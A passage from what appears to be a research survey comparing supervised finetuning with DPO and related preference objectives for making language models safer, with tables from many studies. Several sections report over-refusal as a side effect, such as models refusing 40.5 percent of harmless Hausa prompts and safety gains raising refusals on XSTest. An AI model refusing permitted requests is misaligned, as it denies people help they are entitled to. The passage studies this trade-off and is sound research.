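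These gains probably overstate the value of the penalty. The SFT models trained for one pass over the data, whereas the ORPO models trained for up to ten, and the researchers kept the best checkpoint. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more training. The reward model was also trained on the preference pairs in the same dataset, so it rewarded the distinctions that ORPO teaches and SFT leaves out.

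### A fairer comparison in translation

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, compared the methods more evenly. They started each method from the same 13-billion-parameter translation model, ALMA-13B-LoRA, and trained it on about 22,000 preference pairs. Most source sentences had three translations, one from a person, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA itself. Two automatic quality models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored all three. The highest-scoring translation became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, although even the rejected translation was often good.

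Their objective, CPO, drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)]\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The contrastive term falls only when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so raising the likelihood of both equally improves only the SFT term. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over five languages in each direction.

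| Training | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 82.7 | 92.8 | 81.5 | 86.7 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 82.4 | 92.5 | 82.0 | 88.4 |
| DPO | 82.1 | 92.3 | 81.4 | 86.6 |
| CPO | 85.7 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 89.1 |

According to Xu and colleagues, a difference of at least 1.24 points on either metric should agree with human judgement about 80 percent of the time. CPO's lead over SFT is at least that large for translations from English but not for translations into English, where SFT alone achieved more than half of CPO's gain. Removing either term from the CPO loss made the results worse, and adding the SFT term to DPO improved DPO significantly.

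The same metrics were used to select the training data and to evaluate the models. As a check, four bilingual speakers rated 400 translations from Chinese, giving CPO an average of 5.16 out of 6 and the starting model 4.86. They didn't rate the SFT model, so there is no human comparison between SFT and CPO.

CPO worked better when the rejected translations were realistic. When the researchers instead created them by randomly deleting and swapping words in the chosen translations, the KIWI-XXL score for translations from English fell from 85.7 to 83.1. Ren and Sutherland's measurements suggest why. SFT already makes scrambled text less likely, so penalizing it adds little. But SFT makes fluent rejected responses more likely, which a penalty can correct.

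More recent work has focused on the problem of penalizing rejected responses too strongly. Cho and colleagues show that the rejected response can dominate DPO's updates, which may move probability to responses outside the pair. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the three-factor analysis to models that process both images and text, and traces a similar problem to large updates on rejected responses that the model already separates easily from the chosen ones.

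### Does it matter if the model never writes the rejected response?

A rise in the probability of one particular rejected response hardly matters unless the model also writes similar responses more often. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, SFT raised the average log-probability of the chosen responses from about −130 to −90. A log-probability of −90 is a chance of roughly one in $10^{39}$, so even after training on such a response, a model would practically never write it word for word.

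The two can move in opposite directions. If the rejected response complies with a harmful request, its log-probability is the sum of two parts:

$$\log \pi(y_r \mid x) = \log \pi(\text{comply} \mid x) + \log \pi(y_r \mid \text{comply}, x)$$

The log probability of a rejected response that complies with a request is the log probability that the model complies at all plus the log probability that it uses that exact wording if it does. Suppose SFT lowers the probability of compliance from 40 to 26 percent, which subtracts 0.43 from the first term. If the model also learns the dataset's style, this might add 1.5 to the second. The rejected response then becomes almost three times as likely, although the model complies less often. The curves in the ORPO pilot combine both terms, so they can't show whether SFT made the model more likely to behave the way the rejected responses do.

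Ren suggests that the early rise helps to explain why SFT alone may not be enough to align a model, because SFT makes a wide range of similar responses more likely, including badly aligned ones. That may be right, but showing it would require counting harmful answers among the model's own samples. Ren also notes that the thesis's experiments on language models cover only models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. A current model that has already had assistant training has less general style left to learn from a preference dataset, so the shared rise may well be smaller.

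The ORPO results also suggest that a model can perform well without rejected responses becoming less likely. The best models in that paper were versions of Mistral-7B trained at $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight at which the rejected responses' log-probabilities did not fall. It may be enough for the log-probabilities of chosen responses to rise more than those of rejected ones.

Still, counting sampled answers can miss real changes. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compared original and rewritten versions of the same prompts on one safety-trained model. In nearly every pair, a standard refusal was more probable after the rewritten prompt, even though the model refused none of the rewritten prompts. Finetuning on data built from such prompts then weakened a model's safety more than finetuning on simple rewrites did. The responses that became more likely here were refusals, not harmful responses,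 but the result suggests that a tendency too weak to appear in a model's answers can still affect how later training changes the model. A developer who plans further finetuning after SFT therefore has some reason to track the probability of the kinds of answer the model doesn't give, as well as the answers it does give.

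## Which objective gives the safer model on the same safety data?

Neither chosen-only SFT nor contrastive training such as DPO reliably gives the safer model. SFT tends to move a model towards the safety level of the chosen responses, however safe it was before training, while DPO usually keeps it closer to its starting point. SFT can therefore improve an unsafe model more than DPO does, but it can also make a safe model lose most of its safety.

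### Alpaca-7B on 14,000 safety pairs

In 2024, Duan and colleagues took one pair for each of the 14,016 training prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF and trained Alpaca-7B on these pairs with several losses. They scored the trained models' answers with a reward model fitted to the safety labels in the same dataset. The score has no fixed range, and lower means less harm. They also had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of the original Alpaca, prioritizing harmlessness, and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

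| Training | Harmfulness score | GPT-4 win rate over Alpaca | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | – | 38.61 |
| Chosen-only SFT | −0.35 | 35.08% | 33.20 |
| DPO | −1.02 | 32.43% | 38.61 |
| SLiC-HF | −1.40 | 39.25% | 38.66 |
| SimPO | −0.57 | 28.70% | 38.41 |
| IPO | 0.55 | 24.40% | 38.53 |
| Unlearning the rejected responses | 1.21 | 20.13% | 38.63 |

SLiC-HF, SimPO and IPO are related to DPO. SLiC-HF stops pushing a pair apart once the chosen response has a large enough lead over the rejected one, SimPO drops the reference model, and IPO trains toward a lead of fixed size. Unlearning does the reverse of SFT, lowering the probability of the rejected responses and ignoring the chosen ones.

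DPO, SLiC-HF and SimPO all beat chosen-only SFT on the harmfulness score, but IPO did not. DPO's lead depended on $\beta$. The result in the table is for $\beta = 0.1$. At 0.3 the score was 0.06 and at 0.5 it was 0.50, both worse than SFT.

GPT-4 slightly preferred the SFT model to the DPO model. Win rates below 50 percent don't mean the models got worse, because many comparisons were ties. GPT-4 also took helpfulness and detail into account, and a separate reward model rated the DPO model's answers less helpful than the SFT model's. The gap in win rates is under three percentage points, so it may also be due to chance.

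The SFT runs used a learning rate 100 times that of the DPO runs, so the drop in MMLU may not be due to imitation alone. SFT with a lower learning rate might have kept more of the model's knowledge, but it might also have changed the model's safety less.

### The starting model matters

Duan and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other models, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Qwen2-1.5B. Microsoft had already trained Phi-3-mini with SFT and DPO. Qwen2-1.5B had no safety training beyond whatever its developers had included in the base model. Duan and colleagues first taught it to follow instructions. The table gives harmfulness scores.

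| Training | Alpaca-7B | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −14.93 | 5.61 |
| Chosen-only SFT | −0.35 | 0.96 | 2.40 |
| DPO | −1.02 | −14.64 | 4.30 |
| SLiC-HF | −1.40 | −14.65 | 4.08 |
| SimPO | −0.57 | −13.45 | 3.60 |
| IPO | 0.55 | −14.33 | 4.15 |

The three models' scores started more than 20 points apart, and chosen-only SFT brought them within 3 points of one another, as expected if SFT moves a model towards the distribution of the chosen responses. DPO changed the scores by only 2.4, 0.3 and 1.3 points.

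For Qwen2-1.5B, the larger change was an improvement, and SFT beat every contrastive loss trained on the same pairs. SFT also had a higher win rate than DPO in GPT-4's evaluation, 26 percent against 15 percent. For Phi-3-mini, the larger change made the model much less safe. Its original answers were much safer than the human-labelled chosen responses, and imitating those responses removed nearly all of its advantage over the other two models. In GPT-4's evaluation, the finetuned model's answers beat the original's in only 2 percent of comparisons.

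The damage came from the responses the model imitated, not from SFT itself. When the researchers instead finetuned Phi-3-mini on responses generated under an instruction to avoid harm, its score improved slightly, to −15.50.

Of the three models, Phi-3-mini is the closest to a current assistant because it had already had safety training, and developers now rarely release an assistant without it. None of the contrastive losses made it safer either. The best result from training on the human pairs left it only slightly less safe than before.

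### A small study in which SFT won

In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) compared the methods on the HH dataset with OPT-350M, the small model from the ORPO pilot. A reward model scored each answer, and Pant counted an answer as harmless if its score passed one threshold and as helpful if it passed a slightly higher one.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Average score on harmful prompts |
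|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% | −3.60 |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | −3.52 |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | −3.58 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | −3.68 |

In Pant's results, SFT alone had the highest harmlessness rate, while SFT followed by DPO had the highest helpfulness rate and the highest average of the two. Pant nevertheless concludes that the combined training was best on all measures.

The harmlessness results are too close to rank the four models. Each rate comes from 50 prompts, so SFT beat DPO by six answers and the combined training by two. The average scores differ by at most 0.16 on a scale that ran from about −10 to 3, and by that measure the combined model was the least safe. The improvement in helpfulness over the untrained model is large enough to be real.

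The comparison also put DPO at a disadvantage. SFT made two passes over the data and updated all the model's parameters, whereas DPO made one pass and trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA, a method that saves memory). When DPO ran alone, it started from a model that could hardly hold a conversation. Pant notes that some of the untrained model's answers were empty or irrelevant, which also distorts that model's scores.

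The measurement has other limits. Pant picked the harmful prompts by searching for "kill", "murder" and "rape", so they barely test for subtler harms. Pant also cut the answers off at 50 tokens. The reward model had been trained partly on HH preferences. Duan and colleagues used the same reward model as a general check on answer quality, and in their test on Alpaca-7B it scored DPO above SFT, so the choice of reward model doesn't explain why the studies disagree.

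### Separating bad chosen responses from missing rejected ones

Duan and colleagues' additional runs on Alpaca-7B help to separate the effect of imitating harmful chosen responses from that of discarding the rejected ones.

Alpaca generated new responses to the training prompts, with one of eleven instructions placed before each prompt, such as a request to avoid anything dangerous, illegal or racist. The instruction was removed before training so that the model would learn to answer this way without being told to. These responses could replace the human-labelled chosen ones. The table gives the resulting harmfulness scores.

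| | Human-labelled chosen responses | Generated chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, without the rejected responses | −0.35 | −1.44 |
| DPO, with the human-labelled rejected responses | −1.02 | −2.97 |

Switching from SFT to DPO improved the score by 0.67 with the human-labelled chosen responses and by 1.53 with the generated ones. Replacing the human-labelled chosen responses with generated ones improved it by 1.09 under SFT and by 1.95 under DPO. Taken at face value, the bad chosen responses hurt the score more than leaving out the rejected ones did, and the rejected responses helped more when the chosen ones were better.

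But the arms with generated responses also used eleven chosen responses for each prompt instead of one, and the extra data alone could account for much of the gain. When the researchers ran DPO on the full set of about 297,000 human-labelled pairs, the score fell to −3.16, slightly better than with the generated responses. The full set has the same prompts and the same kind of flawed chosen responses, so quantity matters.

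Another run tested how much the chosen responses had contributed to DPO in the first place. It removed them from the loss, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\big(1 + e^{\beta\,\Delta(y_r)}\big)$$

This objective is the DPO loss with the chosen response's log-ratio fixed at zero. The model trained with it scored −0.91, compared with −1.02 for ordinary DPO, so the rejected responses accounted for almost all of DPO's safety improvement on this dataset.

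Two differences could explain why the DPO form worked when plain unlearning barely changed the model. The DPO form pushes down a rejected response with a weight that starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the response becomes less likely, whereas plain unlearning keeps pushing. The runs also differed in more than the loss, because the unlearning run included ordinary examples to stop the model from breaking down, and these may have limited how much it changed.

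The human-labelled chosen responses are still better than the rejected ones. A model finetuned on the rejected responses scored 2.77, about 3 points worse than one finetuned on the chosen responses. But a response only had to be better than the rejected one to be chosen, which was a low standard for the responses Alpaca learned to imitate.

### D²O keeps only the human-labelled rejected responses

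Duan and colleagues built a method on this observation, *distributional dispreference optimization* (D²O). It works as follows:

1. Take a prompt and a response that people labelled unsafe.
2. Have the model write eleven responses of its own to the prompt, under the instructions to avoid harm.
3. Compute the log-ratio $\Delta$ of each response.
4. Average the log-ratios of the eleven generated responses, and train the model to raise this average above the log-ratio of the unsafe response.
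5. After the first 200 steps, occasionally replace some of the generated responses with new ones from the model in training.

With $K$ generated responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ and one unsafe response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D}^2\text{O}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Delta(y_i) - \alpha\,\Delta(y_r)\right)$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.1 in the main experiment. The general form allows a different reference model for each side, but the researchers used the original Alpaca for both.

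D²O differs from running DPO on eleven separate pairs only in that it averages the log-ratios of the generated responses before applying the logistic function. This protects against a harmful generated response. Suppose ten of the eleven responses are clean and have log-ratios of 5, one is harmful and has a log-ratio of −15, and the unsafe human-labelled response has one of −10. DPO treats the harmful response's pair as misranked and gives it a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.18 for each clean pair. It therefore pushes up the harmful response more than three times as hard as any clean one, while D²O pushes up all eleven equally.

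D²O reached a harmfulness score of −4.27 on Alpaca-7B, with no loss on MMLU and a GPT-4 win rate of 62 percent. It scored −3.81 on Qwen2-1.5B, far better than any other method, and −15.13 on Phi-3-mini, slightly better than the original model. In a blind test on 200 prompts, two students rated its answers less harmful than those of DPO trained on the full dataset, and about as helpful.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time:

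| Version | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| Full method | −4.27 |
| Without new samples during training | −4.21 |
| Without averaging (DPO on the same data) | −2.97 |
| Without the generated responses | −0.91 |
| Without the instructions to avoid harm | 1.09 |

Without the instructions (last row), the model's own responses were hardly better than the unsafe ones, and training achieved almost nothing. So D²O needs good responses to contrast with the rejected ones, and it gets these from the model itself. It doesn't show that a model can become safe from rejected responses alone.

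### Learning from harmful examples only

In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) used no safe answers to harmful prompts. They trained several base models with the SFT loss on 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and with a penalty on up to 1,000 harmful prompts with harmful answers. They compared this with SFT on the same prompts, with safe answers from GPT-3.5 in place of the harmful ones.

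One of the two penalties tested is the likelihood penalty, $-\log(1 - P(y))$, which is ORPO's penalty with the odds of the missing chosen response set to 1. It makes a harmful answer less likely but doesn't control which answers become more likely instead. A model that learns not to write "leave a threatening note" might write "leave a threatening letter".

The semantic penalty is meant to prevent this. A language model represents each token as a vector, its *embedding*, and tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. At each position in a harmful answer, the method averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, and pushes this average away from the embedding of the harmful token. The reward for moving is the squared distance, which for two vectors of length 1 is

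$$\lVert e_1 - e_2 \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(e_1, e_2)$$

If "note" and "letter" have a cosine similarity of 0.95, moving all the probability from one to the other scores only 0.1, while moving it to an unrelated word with a similarity of 0 scores 2.

The table counts harmful answers to 518 test prompts, as flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool.

| Model and number of safety examples | SFT on safe answers | Likelihood penalty | Semantic penalty |
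|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, 1,000 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-7B, 100 | 80 | 55 | 5 |
| Llama-13B, 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama-13B, 100 | 75 | 74 | 6 |

With 1,000 examples, all three methods worked well. With 100, the semantic penalty did far better than the other two, and on the larger model the likelihood penalty was no better than SFT. The advantage in the small-data case therefore came mostly from the form of the penalty rather than from harmful examples being more informative in themselves. Most of SFT's failures were on one of the four test sets, I-CoNa, which accounted for 70 of the 80 harmful answers from Llama-7B.

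The penalised models' safety data contained no refusals, but the models still began to refuse harmless prompts as they became safer. On XSTest, their trade-off between safety and over-refusal was the same as that of the models trained on safe answers. Removing refusals from the training data is therefore not enough to prevent over-refusal.

These results don't apply directly to the rejected half of a preference dataset. The moderation tool had classified every harmful example as harmful in itself, whereas a rejected response may be safe and merely worse than its partner. The researchers decided against using preference datasets for this reason.

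### Comparisons on newer models

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained more recent models on harmful questions in four languages and tested them in ten. They compared SFT on safe responses with several contrastive and related losses, although the SFT responses may not have been exactly the pairs' chosen responses. The table gives the average percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded on two test sets, MultiJail and PKU-SafeRLHF. KTO uses individual responses labeled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs, and rDPO is a version of DPO that allows for wrong labels.

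| Training | Qwen-3-8B, MultiJail | Qwen-3-8B, PKU | Llama-3-8B, MultiJail | Llama-3-8B, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 22.1 | 21.2 | 15.8 |
| SFT | 17.1 | 19.0 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| DPO | 19.5 | 18.9 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| rDPO | 19.7 | 18.7 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| KTO | 18.7 | 18.0 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| ORPO | 19.1 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| SimPO | 19.3 | 18.6 | 11.1 | 10.4 |

SFT was best in the first column and close to the best in the last, and it clearly beat DPO in both. The two tied in the other two columns. The Qwen results understate the gains from training, because invalid answers count as failures and Qwen-3-8B could hardly write valid Swahili. Without Swahili, its MultiJail average falls from 13.5 percent to 8.3 after SFT and to 11.2 after DPO.

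SFT and DPO differed more consistently in their side effects than in safety. On MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, SFT lowered the scores of all four models that Qin and colleagues tested, by between 5 and 31 percentage points, while DPO left three of the four almost unchanged. After SFT, Llama-3-8B scored 17.7 percent, which is worse than guessing among four options, so it had probably stopped answering in the expected format. But SFT raised Qwen-3-8B's score on a mathematics test from 65 to 73 percent.

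*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) used PKU-SafeRLHF pairs translated into Hausa to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first with SFT on the chosen responses and then, for one copy, with DPO. All the trained models refused all 500 harmful test prompts. The untrained model did too, mainly because it could barely write Hausa, so the test can't show which method is safer.

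After SFT on 3,000 human-corrected examples, the model refused 40.5 percent of harmless prompts. DPO cut this to 11 percent but also lowered the fluency score of the refusals from 0.24 to 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before SFT, the model had refused 9.6 percent of harmless prompts, with the same fluency score of 0.02 and almost the same helpfulness score as the DPO model. DPO seems to have undone most of what SFT had taught, including both the over-refusal and the more fluent refusals, rather than refining it.

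The expert-written dataset on Islamic ethics allows a rare test of what rejected responses add when the chosen ones are good. Sencar and colleagues trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The baseline was trained with SFT on about 2.9 million general examples and then DPO on about 195,000 general pairs. The second version added the experts' answers to the SFT stage, and the third also added their preference pairs to the DPO stage. The prompts in those pairs all came from the SFT set, so the pairs mainly added the rejected responses.

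The three lead experts then compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them.

| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against added SFT data | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline against added SFT data and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Added SFT data against added SFT data and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

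Imitating the experts' answers made a large difference, and adding the rejected responses made a small one that could easily be chance (p = 0.166). The experts' low agreement makes a modest improvement hard to detect. Part of the gain from SFT may reflect length, since answers grew from an average of 152 words to 340. Length is not a problem in the final comparison, because both models wrote answers of about the same length.

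The result suggests that rejected responses add much less when the chosen ones are good. However, every version had a DPO stage, so the experiment didn't compare SFT with DPO directly, and the experts judged how well responses fit a set of religious and ethical principles, not how harmless they were. Adding the new answers to the SFT data also did no broad damage to general knowledge, probably because they made up only about a thousandth of that data. The baseline scored 56.3 on MMLU, and the version with the new answers scored 56.0.

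Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF, starting from the same finetuned LLaMA-7B. For their safety data, they kept only PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, so that the chosen responses were safe. DPO and PPO gave the safest models. ORPO, whose loss includes imitation of the chosen response, was the least safe of the four on prompts from other datasets. They didn't run SFT on the safe chosen responses, which would have been the fairest test of imitation on these data.

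### The results side by side

| Data | Model | Objectives | Measure | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 14,000 pairs (Duan and colleagues) | Alpaca-7B | SFT, DPO, SLiC-HF, SimPO, IPO | Harmfulness score | SLiC-HF, then DPO |
| The same | Alpaca-7B | The same | GPT-4 win rate | SLiC-HF, then SFT |
| The same | Phi-3-mini | The same | Harmfulness score | SLiC-HF and DPO, though the untrained model was safer |
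| The same | Qwen2-1.5B | The same | Harmfulness score | SFT |
| HH (Pant) | OPT-350M | SFT, DPO, SFT then DPO | Harmless answers to 50 prompts | SFT, within chance |
| 100 harmful prompts (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham) | Llama-7B and 13B | SFT on safe answers, two penalties on harmful ones | Harmful answers | Semantic penalty |
| PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe response, plus general pairs (Janiak and colleagues) | LLaMA-7B | PPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO | Safety rated by a language model | DPO and PPO |
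| Harmful questions in four languages (Qin and colleagues) | Qwen-3-8B | SFT, DPO, rDPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO | Successful harmful prompts | SFT on one test set, KTO on the other |
| The same | Llama-3-8B | The same | The same | rDPO on one test set, KTO on the other |
| PKU-SafeRLHF in Hausa (Lemofouet and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | SFT, SFT then DPO | Refusals of harmful prompts | Tie at 100 percent |
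| The same | Qwen2.5-7B | The same | Refusals of harmless prompts | SFT then DPO |
| Expert-written answers and pairs (Sencar and colleagues) | Gemma 3-4B | SFT data alone, SFT data and pairs | Expert preference | No clear winner |

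## When does the comparison teach more than the better response alone?

A comparison teaches more than the chosen response alone mainly when the model already writes better responses than the chosen ones, or when the rejected responses isolate a mistake the model still makes. If the chosen responses are much better than the model's own and the rejected ones are typical of what it already writes, SFT on the chosen responses alone works about as well as DPO.

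### Improving a model with responses worse than its own

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, filtered the UltraFeedback pairs to remove every response written by a model ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open assistant. The remaining chosen responses were worse than what the two assistants in the experiment could already write. The researchers trained each assistant with either SFT on the chosen responses or DPO on the pairs, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

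| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 | 24.9 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 | 8.9 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 | 26.3 |

SFT made both models worse, as one would expect from imitating weaker models, while DPO made both slightly better. For the larger model, the two methods ended up 8.4 points apart, with 7.8 points due to SFT's loss and only 0.6 to DPO's gain.

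Geng and colleagues call their explanation the *delta learning hypothesis*. It holds that in some preference pairs, the chosen response is no better than what the model can already write, so SFT on it doesn't help. Under the hypothesis, training on the difference between the two responses still teaches the model to write better responses than the chosen one. If that is right, it supports the defence of the HH dataset as a source of comparisons, since a pair of bad responses could improve a model that is better than both.

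### Three bold headings against two

Geng and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a quality they could count exactly, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. They trained the model on responses with fixed numbers of headings and then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Headings in the chosen response | Headings in the rejected response | Headings the model then wrote |
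|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings lowered the model's heading count towards three. DPO on the same responses, each paired with a response that had two headings, raised the count to 81. Reversing the pairs almost eliminated headings, and pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, so the effect came from the difference between the responses rather than from DPO in general.

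The model extrapolated far beyond anything in its training data, but it severely overshot, turning nearly every word into a new heading. The DPO loss rewards widening the chosen response's lead over the rejected one and has no term that marks three headings as the right number. SFT wasn't exact either, since it produced almost 25 headings after training on examples with nine, but it moved in the direction of its examples each time.

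The result also limits how far a theorem by Pan and colleagues applies. They prove that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a good response that never appears in the data. But a real model's responses share parameters, so training on some responses can change the probability of others. Here, DPO made responses with 81 headings common, although the training pairs contained nothing like them.

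The same could happen with the wording of refusals. If the chosen refusals in a dataset repeat the user's premise slightly more often than the rejected responses do, DPO could train the model to repeat it habitually.

### Larger differences in quality

The headings experiment used a trivial quality, so Geng and colleagues next had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and paired its answers with those of a related 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model's answers were the chosen ones, so none was better than what it could already write. DPO on these pairs raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. These differences are small, but their order matches what the hypothesis predicts.

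The gains were much larger on a model with SFT but no preference training. Starting from the SFT version of Tülu 3, Geng and colleagues compared its standard preference dataset with much cheaper ones. In the standard dataset, strong models write the responses and GPT-4o scores them, at a cost of about $10,000. In the cheaper datasets, one small model writes every chosen response and an even smaller one writes every rejected response, with no judge.

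| Preference data for DPO | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Standard Tülu 3 dataset | Several strong models | 63.0 |

The best cheap dataset matched the standard one, but a model with a lower average score can still be stronger on individual subjects. Qwen 2.5 3B, which supplied responses for the training data, scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the 31.2 of the model being trained. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a clearer case of extrapolation, because the trained model rose from 12.2 to 36.1, well above the Qwen model's 17.8.

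Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the rating gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then the gains levelled off. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the one being trained. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model improved the trained model more than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model did. That comparison puts SFT at a slight disadvantage, because the trained model had already been finetuned on strong responses.

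*Olmo 3* adopted the method and reports that further SFT on responses from Qwen3-32B made the model worse, while pairing the same kind of responses with worse ones gave it something useful to learn. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model include 125,000 pairs built this way. Another 125,000 came from a pool of 23 models with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and 10,000 were multi-turn conversations.

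### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The student has a vector of parameters $\theta$ and gives an input $x$ the label 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta \cdot x)$. Two teachers, with vectors $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, each label the input. The first teacher is more accurate, so its label $y_c$ is the chosen one and the other teacher's label $y_r$ is rejected. The training loss is

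$$-\big[\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big] = -(y_c - y_r)\,\theta \cdot x$$

An input on which the teachers agree contributes nothing. Averaged over normally distributed inputs, training moves the student in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the correct one. The better teacher's vector is closer to the correct direction, so subtracting the worse teacher's vector from it leaves a difference that points partly in that direction, however poor both teachers are. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, which can harm the student if they reinforce its own. This rarely happens with many dimensions, because randomly chosen errors are then nearly perpendicular to one another. For a student that is 80 percent accurate and teachers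 that are 70 and 60 percent accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90 percent of teacher pairs would help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If all the errors in that example are exactly perpendicular, the student peaks at about 80.2 percent. With further training in the same direction, its accuracy eventually falls to about 57 percent, below either teacher's. SFT on the better teacher's labels would end at 70 percent, so training on the comparison beats SFT only if it stops in time. The overshoot in the headings experiment was similar.

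The student can improve much more if both teachers err in the same direction, again perpendicular to the student's errors. Most of the teachers' error then cancels in the subtraction, and the student can reach about 87 percent. This may be one reason to pair a large and a small model from the same family, since they probably share many faults. A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, so the proof shows how delta learning can work but doesn't predict how large the gain will be.

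### When DPO is nearly the same as SFT

Pan and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. Their theorem that DPO comes close to SFT applies when the chosen responses are fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones. The proof starts from the gradient of the DPO loss:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(-\beta[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big)$$

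The argument then goes as follows:

1. If $\beta$ is small, the weight $w$ is close to one half for every pair.
2. The rejected responses are draws from the model itself, so their average gradient is zero, because the model's probabilities always add up to one.
3. Only the gradient on the chosen responses is left, and this is the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$.
4. The next-largest term in the approximation is a pull towards the reference model.

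In symbols,

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The proof also assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent given the prompt. The approximation requires $\beta$ times the chosen response's lead to be small. At $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 10 reduces the pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.27, which the approximation still handles well. A lead of 30 reduces it to 0.05, so DPO learns very little from a pair that SFT would still train on at full strength.

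Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on the same SFT version of Tülu 3 that Geng and colleagues used. The chosen response to each prompt was the best of five. The table gives their results with UltraFeedback prompts. The last row comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, which paired the same chosen responses with the worst of the five.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU | IFEval (instructions) | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (mathematics) |
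|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
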